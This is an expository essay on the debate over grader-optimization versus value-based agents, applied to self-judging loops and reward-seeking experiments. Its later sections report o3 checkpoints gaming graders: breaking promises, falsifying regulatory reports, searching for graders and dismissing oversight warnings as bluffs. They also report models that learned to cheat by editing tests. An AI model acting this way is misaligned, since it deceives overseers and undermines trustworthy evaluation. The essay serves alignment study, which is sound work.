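1. An agent whose motive is to get high evaluations wants the evaluations, not the thing they are supposed to measure.
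2. If such an agent can search through enough plans, it will find some that fool the grader.
3. Nobody can build a grader that withstands this search.
4. An agent that values the thing itself has no motive to fool its own judgment, and if it can reason about its own thinking, it will steer away from doing so.

If all four hold, designers should try to create an agent that wants diamonds rather than trying to perfect a grader for an agent that wants good grades. Rohin Shah and Steven Byrnes, two other alignment researchers, raised detailed objections to the argument in online discussions. Charles Foster, who had commented on Turner's drafts, defended it.

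### A mother and two possible sons

Turner imagines a boy who neglects his schoolwork and a mother who can choose what he will care about. She can have *value-child*, who cares about working hard and behaving well, or *evaluation-child*, who cares about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

At first both children study. Each day, evaluation-child picks the plan that his mental model of his mother rates highest. As he gets smarter, he notices flaws in her judgment. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly favors plans that keep her son near him, so the boy studies a little less and spends more time around the gym. Much later he discovers that if he writes certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million, where a good plan used to get 8 or 9. Value-child cares about working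 hard, and scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work, so he has no reason to look for such a trick.

Evaluation-child doesn't have to tamper with his real mother's judgment, because he exploits a model of it in his head. Turner argues that the grader doesn't even have to exist. An agent could aim for plans that Albert Einstein would rate highly if he thought about them for a while, even though Einstein is dead. Grader-optimization therefore differs from wireheading, in which an agent takes control of an actual measurement.

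### Wanting the evaluation

Turner argues that evaluation-child's goal is not at all close to the goal of working hard, even though his mother's evaluations roughly track hard work. He compares two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white ones. Their goals differ, but if both became superintelligent, both would make diamonds. By contrast, an agent that wants high evaluations of its diamond plans would make diamonds only if no other plan got a better rating.

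The premise concerns what a trained agent wants, not how its developers trained it. Suppose a developer gives an agent a reward of 1 whenever it touches a diamond. Each reward strengthens whatever computation led to the touch. That could be a tendency to approach diamonds, a tendency to approach anything that glitters, or a search for whatever brings reward. Training strengthens any of these that lead the agent to touch diamonds. The reward shapes the agent in every case, but the agent seeks reward only in the last. Turner therefore does not object to using a grader during training if the resulting agent cares about diamonds.

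Good behaviour in training doesn't show which motive an agent has learned. Foster gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to reach a coin. The agent may be heading for the coin or for the right-hand end of the level, where the coin is. The two motives lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

Turner also complains that grader-optimization sets one part of a system against another, because the actor tries to trick the grader while the grader tries not to be tricked. He quotes a comparison to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Shah objects that an agent isn't working against itself if it has no standard besides its grader's rating. It would need another standard to regard a high rating as a mistake, and without one, a high rating is simply its goal.

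Turner presents a character named Bill as a clear case of a grader-optimizer. Bill wants only to believe that he has acquired diamonds, and he studies neuroscience to learn how to delude himself better. Shah agrees that Bill won't make any diamonds, but sees nothing incoherent in his goal, which looks mistaken only to somebody who wanted him to make diamonds.

Foster conceded that he had claimed too much about agents without a second opinion. Turner replied that he had meant the agent and its designers together. Shah answered that designers also have different goals from an agent that values things directly, unless they instilled exactly the values they intended. Shah's point removes one of Turner's reasons for thinking grader-optimization unnatural, but it does not affect the first premise, since Bill wants the evaluation and not the diamonds.

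### Searching for plans, and whether an agent can avoid it

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent that can take any of 10 actions at each step has 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans. The highest-rated option tends to be overrated, an effect called the optimizer's curse, and searching through every possible plan makes this effect as strong as it can be.

Turner adds that the worst tricks may also be the most common. Suppose the agent chooses among k actions at each of T steps. A trick that takes up the first n steps leaves the remaining T − n steps free, so k^(T − n) plans contain it. If evaluation-child needs 30 steps to talk his model of his mother into the top rating, but only 20 to write an AI program that will do the persuading, then with 10 actions per step, 10¹⁰ times as many plans contain the program as contain the direct persuasion. Even if he picked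 at random among the top-rated plans, he would almost certainly release a dangerous AI.

Turner expects the problem to be mild when an agent has only a few possible actions. He also doesn't think comparing a few plans makes someone a grader-optimizer. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun is using a grader but isn't aiming at its output. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

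Byrnes had objected that human brains choose plans in roughly the way Turner was criticizing, and that he saw no feasible way to build a highly capable AI that doesn't do the same. After the two talked, Turner blamed his own unclear writing and added a definition of grader-optimization, in which the grader's output is the main or only quantity that the actor optimizes. Byrnes later distinguished ordinary people from hedonists. He said it is almost a tautology that people do what feels to them like a good idea, but only a hedonist thinks about how to get that feeling and does whatever will produce it. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this.

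Other critics doubted that designers could avoid building systems that search for high-scoring plans. One pointed out that avoiding them would work only if planning turned out not to be useful, or if everyone could be persuaded to give it up. Turner replied that he objected to making the grader's output the goal of planning, not to planning itself.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, argued that an agent that searches for the highest-rated plan would outcompete one that doesn't. Turner thinks the reverse, because an agent that considers every plan must also consider the ones most likely to corrupt its judgment and spend effort defending against them. An agent that ignores most plans avoids that effort.

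Dai still objected that an agent can come across a harmful plan even if it only picks the best of the plans it considers. People search in this limited way, yet many join cults or adopt crazy ideologies, sometimes after sincere attempts to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepted that such ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that a grader-optimizer sets out to find them and people don't.

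Dai also mentioned charitable funders, who read many proposals, some written to win the funders over. Funders try to make their evaluation more robust, and nobody considers this hopeless. Turner replied that funders have to do this because the world already contains people who seek status and power, but that a designer starting from scratch has no reason to create more agents like them.

Shah found it hard to say where grader-optimization begins. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes. It predicts the consequences of each, adopts the first one that the agent's diamond value rates as an improvement, and repeats. To Shah, this looked like an ordinary planner working to raise a grader's output, which is what Turner was telling people not to build.

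Turner answered that the two kinds of agent think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman rate the same plans differently, but their pasts have also taught them to think of different ones. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for getting diamonds will think of ways to get diamonds, while one rewarded for high grades will think of studying how the grader works.

This is plausible, but it makes the difference depend on what happened in training, which Turner had set aside to discuss the finished agent. Shah pointed this out and asked how developers would ensure the right training history. Turner also admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition of a grader-optimizer. That matters because he uses the term to reject whole research programmes, including work on agents whose goal is human approval. Shah could see no definition that would exclude those agents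 and still permit Turner's own sketch.

### Whether a grader can hold out

Turner is about 95% confident that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that they will fail even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. Both figures are subjective estimates rather than measurements.

Turner's main reason is that evaluating a plan stops being easier than producing one when the producer knows how the evaluator thinks and designs the plan to exploit it. He adds that a simpler goal doesn't seem to help, because a superintelligent actor whose plans can involve the whole world would also exploit a grader that scores planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe. He concludes that the problem is the design, not the complexity of what people want.

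Turner considers an extreme grader, a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years before they rate it. Among so many plans, he argues, one will contain a sequence that impairs their minds and makes them give it an enormous rating. Dai said that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers, and that if he still couldn't judge the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner replied that the procedure would have to be perfectly robust or the actor would defeat it. His reply doesn't explain how a plan could corrupt people who haven't read it. Still, evaluators who stay safe by refusing to read most plans are of little use.

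Turner accepts one exception, a grader that gives a 1 to a single exact plan and a 0 to all others, because it offers the actor nothing to exploit. He therefore limits his claim to cases where the plan must do what people want but they could not have specified it themselves. He also rejects several fixes to the design. If ratings are capped at 1, some good plans may reach the maximum, but he expects many bad ones to reach it too. He thinks using several graders doesn't help either, because the actor still has a motive to trick each of them.

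Shah disputes this premise most directly. He argues that a grader can have flaws as long as the agent cannot exploit them. The grader could also examine more than the finished plan. If the plan is to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, a grader that sees only the plan may be unable to tell what the sequence does. A grader that can read the reasoning behind the plan, or inspect the agent's whole training history, would be much better able to judge it. The grader could also reject any plan that makes the agent more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

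One argument for Turner's side is that such a grader must withstand everything the agent ever thinks of, even after the agent becomes much smarter. Developers who instil a value instead need reliable rewards only during training. Shah doubts that developers could relax afterwards. He expects that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through lack of caution, and an agent with good values could make the same mistake.

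Neither side can settle this by argument, because the answer depends on how good graders and actors turn out to be. But Turner's conclusion requires the stronger claim, that practically every grader fails, while Shah's objection requires only that a good enough grader be possible.

### Valuing the thing itself

Turner uses *values* to mean influences on an agent's decisions, which he also calls shards. Someone who values candy has thousands of small habits left behind by past rewards. One habit might make getting candy a goal when the person is hungry and candy is within reach, and another might make them salivate when they hear the word "candy". If the second habit disappeared, the person would still value candy. On this account, values don't have to be exact. For example, two people who care about school in slightly different ways will probably both learn a lot.

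It also follows that an agent doesn't normally maximize its values. Its values are rules that steer its choices, and they need not produce a number that could be maximized. Turner suspects that the situation that would most strongly trigger a person's candy habits would be bizarre and have little to do with getting candy.

His argument that such an agent avoids fooling itself assumes that choosing what to think about is a decision like any other. An agent that values diamonds makes this decision according to how many diamonds it expects to result. It could imagine in detail a malicious superintelligence that talks it into a worthless plan, or it could work on better ways to make diamonds. It can predict that the first line of thought would lead to fewer diamonds, so it pursues the second.

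In Turner's account of value-child's first day at school, the boy's friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays he will daydream in mathematics class and learn less. He finds an excuse to leave by asking one of them about the homework. He leaves because he wants to learn, and his high opinion of the plan is a by-product.

A valuing agent can still be badly wrong. One commenter imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, and that an adversary who controlled what the child sees could deceive him. He claims only that the child isn't looking for such errors.

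An agent can also use one of its values to justify a plan that really serves another. Someone who wants luxury might talk themselves into buying a golden laptop by stressing that the purchase stimulates the economy, which appeals to their altruism. Through this kind of motivated reasoning, an agent can search for plans that fool part of its own judgment, even without any grader-optimization. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent is smart enough to reconcile its values, but offers little support.

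If an agent's values are just influences on its decisions, it is unclear what the agent would count as an error. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suggested that the agent is loyal to an ideal standard that its everyday judgment only approximates. It can then foresee that a very wide search would turn up plans that look good to its judgment but are bad by the standard. Dai objected that he doesn't know what his own ideal standard is, and Turner sees no need for one. Foster's simpler proposal is that agents judge things twice, before and after trying them. A person persuaded to try coffee may find it disgusting and learn to distrust similar persuasion. If Foster is right, an agent can try to avoid being fooled without knowing an ideal standard, but only about mistakes it would later recognize.

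### When the values are wrong

Shah's main objection is that an agent will optimize wrongly instilled values just as hard as a flawed grader's output. He asks why the mother wouldn't end up with an *almost-value-child*, who values challenging work and so enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. A developer who means to reward diamonds might by mistake reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, so that it makes diamonds during training but later fills the universe with quartz.

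Turner replied that critics were applying a lesson that holds only for graders. He argued that removing one habit from a person who loves candy doesn't turn what remains into a dangerous approximation. Shah agreed about removing a habit but said he was worried about the agent that values quartz, which has a complete value and uses all its intelligence to pursue the wrong target.

Byrnes makes a similar point from the designer's position. Suppose he wants an agent to make diamonds. If he builds a grader, the agent pursues what the grader counts as diamonds, and may find cases where that differs from what he means. If he instils a value instead, the agent pursues what it counts as diamonds itself, which may also differ from what he means. He would call the result an exploit, but by the agent's definition it is a clever way to make many diamonds. The second design seems free of conflict only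 because the description leaves out the designer, which puts the conflict, in Byrnes's words, "just off-stage".

In another discussion, Turner had answered much the same objection with the example of a child who likes mocha and whose father likes latte. The child isn't looking for ways to deviate from the father's taste. Foster likewise argued that an agent with slightly wrong values has no motive to make them more wrong, and good reason to preserve them. Shah replaced the values in Foster's paragraph with a grader and found that the argument worked equally well. An agent that wants high evaluations doesn't care whether evaluations and diamonds diverge.

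Turner says that value-child would kill people if he had bad values, but he regards this as a different problem from the optimizer's curse. The motives do differ, but Shah is interested in outcomes, and by that measure a world full of quartz is no better than one full of plans with fraudulent ratings.

### What remains in dispute

Foster's best argument for Turner's position is that developers have less to get right with a valuing agent. They need only give it the intended motive, whereas with a grader-optimizer they must also build a grader that the agent can't exploit.

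Shah agrees that there are two difficulties but thinks both come from the difficulty of judging an agent's plans accurately. He argues that developers who can't do this during training will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong values, while those who can already have a robust grader. He calls this reasoning loose, because instilling a value might take a solution that is 80% complete, while a grader-optimizer might need one that is more than 99% complete. Turner's preference depends on that gap, and nobody in the discussion had evidence of its size.

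Turner summarized the disagreement as follows, with his own guesses at Shah's views:

| Task | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent the motive of getting high grades | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Give an agent the intended values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

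Shah and Turner both expect that training with elaborate graders would probably produce agents that value things directly. Shah concludes that the argument changes little in practice, since developers will need good graders to instil good values. Turner thinks it should change research priorities considerably, because otherwise researchers will waste time on graders that nobody can exploit.

Foster suggested avoiding the problem of judging every plan by learning to read an agent's internal reasoning. Developers could then see whether the agent chose a plan because the plan makes diamonds or because the plan would fool the grader. Shah welcomed this but counted it as a way of judging plans accurately. Foster still considered valuing agents more promising, though not obviously so. Shah was undecided but said that, if he had to choose, he would for now prefer grader-optimizers for tasks where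 people don't yet know what they want. An agent that follows an evaluator's judgment can help people work out their goals first, whereas an agent with fixed values needs the right ones from the start.

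## Whether these loops are a search against the model's own values

Turner argues that an agent that cares about its work has no motive to fool its own judgment. In several of these loops, a model kept raising its scores for work that had stopped improving. The model seems to have fooled itself, but whether this counts against Turner's argument depends on what the verdict is and who does the searching.

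### Four questions about each loop

- *Does the model value what the verdict measures, or is the verdict only its reply to a prompt?* Values in Turner's sense influence decisions, so they should also affect what the model does when nobody asks for a grade.
- *Who searches?* It can be the model as it reasons, a script outside the model, or gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps during training.
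- *Does the search aim at the score or at the work?* A writer who tries to improve an essay and misjudges the result has made a mistake but hasn't set out to fool anyone.
- *Would the model reject the result on a fresh look?* If so, the result violates a standard that the model itself can apply.

| Loop | Verdict | Who searches | Aim of the search | Rejected on a fresh look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
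| Essay revision | Reply to a grading prompt; unknown whether the model values it | The model, which reads its marks and rewrites | Unknown | Partly: GPT-3.5 no longer gave the extra marks |
| Best-of-N | Reply to a grading prompt; unknown whether the model values it | A script | The score | No, in Zhou's programming test with Qwen3-1.7B |
| Self-rewarding training | Reply to a grading prompt; unknown whether the model values it | Gradient descent | The score; the model's own aim is unknown | Nearly always in Zhou's arithmetic test, if the model answered first |
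| Majority vote | None: a program counts final answers | Gradient descent | Agreement; the model's own aim is unknown | Unknown |
| Self-set reward | A grade that the model writes and training rewards; unknown whether the model values it | Gradient descent | A high grade; the model's own aim is unknown | Unknown |

The experiments show that the model gives a certain score under a certain prompt, and that a stricter or more lenient prompt can change that score a great deal. None of them establishes what the model values. The essay experiment may be evidence of something more stable. If Pan and colleagues are right that GPT-3.5 takes the same shortcuts as writer and as judge, one standard influences both its writing and its grading, which is close to what Turner means by a value. But they inferred the shared shortcuts from the pattern of scores and did not test for them directly.

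Essay revision is also the closest of the five to a search by the model itself, because GPT-3.5 read its marks before each rewrite. In best-of-N, the model sees no scores while it writes. But Pan and colleagues did not tell the generator or the judge that the other was a language model. Even if the generator was trying to please the judge, nothing in its instructions suggested that the judgment was its own.

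A fresh look also means different things in different experiments. The essay judge could no longer see the earlier rounds, but nothing else changed. In the arithmetic test, the judge solved the problem first and could reason freely, whereas Zhou had not let the generator reason. The judge's better verdicts may come from this extra reasoning rather than from a standard the model already had. Llama 3.1 8B improved in the same way, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers once it had to commit to its own answer.

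### Why the description might fit

The error and the judgment that approves it both come from the same weights. Pan and colleagues suggest that repeated revision leads the model to a "shared adversarial example", an essay that misleads it both as writer and as judge. This resembles Turner's story of evaluation-child, who exploits a model of his mother that exists only in his head, because in both cases the evaluator being fooled is part of the system that fools it.

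It may also seem irrelevant that the developers set up the loop. Advertisers set up many of the situations in which people talk themselves into a bad purchase, but the buyers' judgment still fails by their own standards.

Nothing in the models stopped the exploitation. GPT-3.5 kept rewriting the essays after the human ratings had stalled. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a model worked out the right quantity and then answered 0. If a model that cares about its work tends to protect its own judgment, we might expect it to show this, for example by returning an essay unchanged or saying that the marks had become too generous.

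This absence is informative only where the model had a chance to resist. The model has no such chance in best-of-N. In self-rewarding training, the update comes after the model has written its answers and verdicts, and the model cannot refuse it. In essay revision, the generator could have resisted by returning the same text, but it was told to improve the essay, so even a writer who thought the essay was finished might have complied.

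### Why it might not

In most of the loops, developers chose the score, wrote the script and decided that high scores should change the weights, so the model isn't the one searching. Training can make high-scoring answers more common without giving the model the aim of scoring highly.

Zhou's main experiment shows that this requires little planning. The model had almost no room to think about the judge before it answered, because its reasoning mode was off, yet its wrong answers became much more convincing. The training updates may simply have favoured whatever the judge accepted, which is a simpler explanation than a hidden plan.

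Other models also had this weakness. After the training, judges from three model families all accepted the model's wrong answers to 255 questions where they had not all accepted its earlier answers. For 117 of these questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. Only one of the judges had supplied the reward, so the training found a weakness common to all of them. It is therefore odd to describe the training as a search against this model's values in particular, even though a shared weakness can still be the model's own.

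The same model also often rejects the work when prompted differently, as the fresh essay judge and the answer-first judge did. This suggests that the result went against a standard the model can apply, just as a person's regret the morning after a purchase is evidence that they were fooled. The rejection is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the loop exploited only the prompt and not the model's values. It also leaves open whether the model itself was searching.

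There is less reason to speak of the model's values when it doesn't reject the work, as in the programming test, where Qwen3-1.7B lacked the skill to tell good programs from bad ones.

### How this bears on Turner's fourth premise

A moderate view is that the loops show a model can recognize an error under one prompt and approve it under another, so agents do not automatically avoid their own blind spots. Turner never claimed that they do, since his fourth premise covers only agents that can reason about their own thinking.

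A model would count against the premise only if it valued the work, foresaw that another round would distort its judgment, could stop, and carried on anyway. None of the experiments shows all four. Most used small models that had no information about the loop they were in.

A developer could come closer by telling the model, before the fourth revision, that in earlier runs the marks kept rising after this point while readers' ratings fell. The model could then stop, ask for a human reader or continue. Continuing would be evidence against the premise, provided other tests had shown that the model cared about the essay. If it stopped, it might be reflecting on its own judgment or only doing what the warning suggested.

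### Two writers with the same drafts

Suppose one writer wants to produce a good essay and another wants a high mark. Both believe that vivid detail makes an essay good and that the judge rewards it. They write the same drafts, receive the same marks and lose the same readers when they include too much detail.

The arguments so far cannot distinguish the two writers. In both cases, the same mind makes the error and approves it, and someone else set up the loop. Rising marks and falling quality don't help either, because the two essays are identical. Only the second writer is a grader-optimizer, because they got what they wanted, whereas the first made a mistake about essays and would be glad to hear of it.

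*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Their behaviour differs only when they believe that what the developers intend conflicts with what the grader rewards.

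A third writer might want neither thing and add vivid detail to everything out of habit, because doing so earned good marks in the past. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), an online essay about current models, calls such behaviour a "reward-instilled reflex" and contrasts it with "flexible reward-pursuit". Anyone testing a trained model has to consider all three explanations for its behaviour.

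### How to tell the writers apart

Each of these changes separates at least one writer from the others:

| Change | Wants a good essay | Wants a high mark | Has only a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new judge takes over midway and rewards something the writer considers bad | Carries on as before | Writes what the new judge rewards | Carries on as before |
| The writer learns that nobody will mark the essay | Still tries to improve it | Loses interest | Carries on as before |
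| The writer learns that a certain phrase earns full marks | Reports the flaw or leaves it alone | Uses the phrase | Carries on as before |
| Readers convince the writer that the detail spoils the essay, but the judge still rewards it | Cuts the detail | Keeps the detail | Keeps the detail |

No single change is sure to distinguish all three writers. The writer with a habit can look like the first writer under any of the first three changes, and looks like the second writer under the last. A tester therefore needs the last change and at least one of the others.

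With a language model, every row has complications. A change in the judge may alter the writer's own idea of quality. If an expert judge starts to prefer short essays, a writer who wants to write good essays may conclude that short ones are better. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they changed a model's beliefs about a single authority. They had trained the model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

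A model may still infer that it is being scored when the score is hidden. If a prompt reveals a flaw in the judge, the model may take this as permission to exploit the flaw, or recognize that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences openly in the prompt, some models said they should side with users because graders would reward that. This is the answer the first writer would give, but for the second writer's reason. A better test would let the model discover the flaw during its work and give it an ordinary way to report what it found.

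When a model judges its own work, an experimenter could also vary what the generator is told about the judge. If the generator avoids a trick when told that the judge is another copy of itself, but uses the same trick when told that the judge is a different model, that would be some evidence that it protects its own judgment.

### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, carried out a more careful version of the change of judge. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different authorities prefer. In one copy's documents the grader wants a behaviour and OpenAI's leadership opposes it, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each authority wants and never show an AI model acting on it,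 so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

gap = P(behaviour | grader wants it, leadership opposes it) − P(behaviour | leadership wants it, grader opposes it).

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the leadership.

They first tried the method on three models, trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader, possibly because its training had not fully overcome an existing tendency.

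The main subjects were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then could not finish a programming task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
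|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often without the documents as with those in the first column, so the large gap comes mainly from the second column. There, the model became honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

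The trend was similar for harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version did, whichever authority opposed it. The two versions differed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

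The late version most resembles the writer who wants a high mark, because a fixed habit of breaking promises would not have disappeared when the model's belief about the grader changed. But the evidence comes from one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and documents that the researchers had to revise many times before the method worked. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

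The method does not show why a model follows the grader. It might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid changes to some other goal. These motives could lead to different behaviour once graders lose their power over the model.

### Reasoning openly about graders

Some models write about graders in the reasoning they produce before an answer. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about rewards or oversight that are not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming became more common in o3 over part of its reinforcement learning, in tests of both skill and good behaviour. In one task, the model had to submit a second copy of its private answers to a safety board, and it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

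The increase also appeared in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain it. The late version also began to search its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late versions mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of runs but took a final action aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%. Counting mentions of graders can therefore miss some of the behaviour.

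Safety training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In the report-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs in the late version to 2.7% in the released model, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a programming task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about graders in the first test or only stopped writing about them. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

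*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) reports an experiment close to the one in which a writer learns of a flaw. The model receives a simple instruction and a visible hint that the opposite response earns the reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model did. It did so even when the hint was written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which it decoded by reasoning alone.

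The late version sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that people would review its reasoning whenever it used the hint. In some runs, it concluded the warning was a bluff. The test offers no separate way to report the hint, so a model whose values conflict with using it can only ignore it.

The behaviour also appears in models other than o3. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When the researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been helping it to earn reward.

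*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects further cases. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. They often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so an explicit rationale isn't always evidence of an intent to cheat. In a 2025 test by the evaluation organization METR, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the ordinary prompt and 70% with a prompt that prohibited it.

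### An aim or a reflex

These findings leave open how much of a model's everyday behaviour is aimed at a grader. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that many familiar faults are reflexes. A user can easily get Claude Opus to agree that a habit is unwelcome, but will find it nearly impossible to make the model drop the habit. A model that wanted to please the user, or a judge standing in for the user, should change its behaviour when it learns what would please them.

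A co-author of the metagaming study objected, citing the experiment with invented documents. The essay's author already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and replied that this depends on the situation and is less common in ordinary use than in tasks that resemble training. Højmark and colleagues also treat this adaptation as a property of a model in a given kind of task. The same model can then behave like the mark-seeking writer in a programming test and, in conversation, like the writer with a habit.

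It is also uncertain whether a model that aims at reward would want it for its own sake or as part of a long-term plan. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that only a model interested in immediate reward would take such an obvious hint, because one with a long-term plan would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers disagreed, because the late version had not yet had safety training and so had little reason to think that openly seeking reward would have bad consequences for it.

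### Why an outside grader is a different case

In all of these tests, the grader is separate from the model being tested. The late version of o3 could recall in its reasoning that the leadership wanted honesty, predict that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and choose to satisfy the grader. Its reasoning included both standards and the conflict between them. When a model judges its own work, the same weights apply the standard in both writing and judging, so a flaw the model detects while writing may also be detected and marked down when it judges.

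A self-judging loop is therefore easiest to exploit when the model misses the flaw both as writer and as judge, in which case there is no deliberate deception. The writer could still deceive the judge deliberately if it has information the judge lacks, for example because the judge reads the answer without the reasoning behind it. But the writer would then be treating the judge as a separate party.

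Fooling an outside grader may also serve the model's own values, as cheating serves a student who wants only the diploma. The o3 results support Turner's concern that training can produce agents that pursue evaluations, but they don't test his fourth premise, which is about agents that value the work itself. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models exploit graders less. Even a consistent trend wouldn't help test the premise, because it could reflect what the models want as easily as how well they protect their own judgment.

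However, training on exploits might create the aim that the self-judging experiments do not show. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In a choice between two coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-oss-120B and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the cheating, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

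Training on a model's own verdicts might have a similar effect when it rewards convincing wrong answers. Researchers could measure the gap in a model like Zhou's before and after such training, using documents in which the model's own grading prompt rewards one thing and readers want another. If the gap grew, the model would have adopted as its own aim a search that began in gradient descent.
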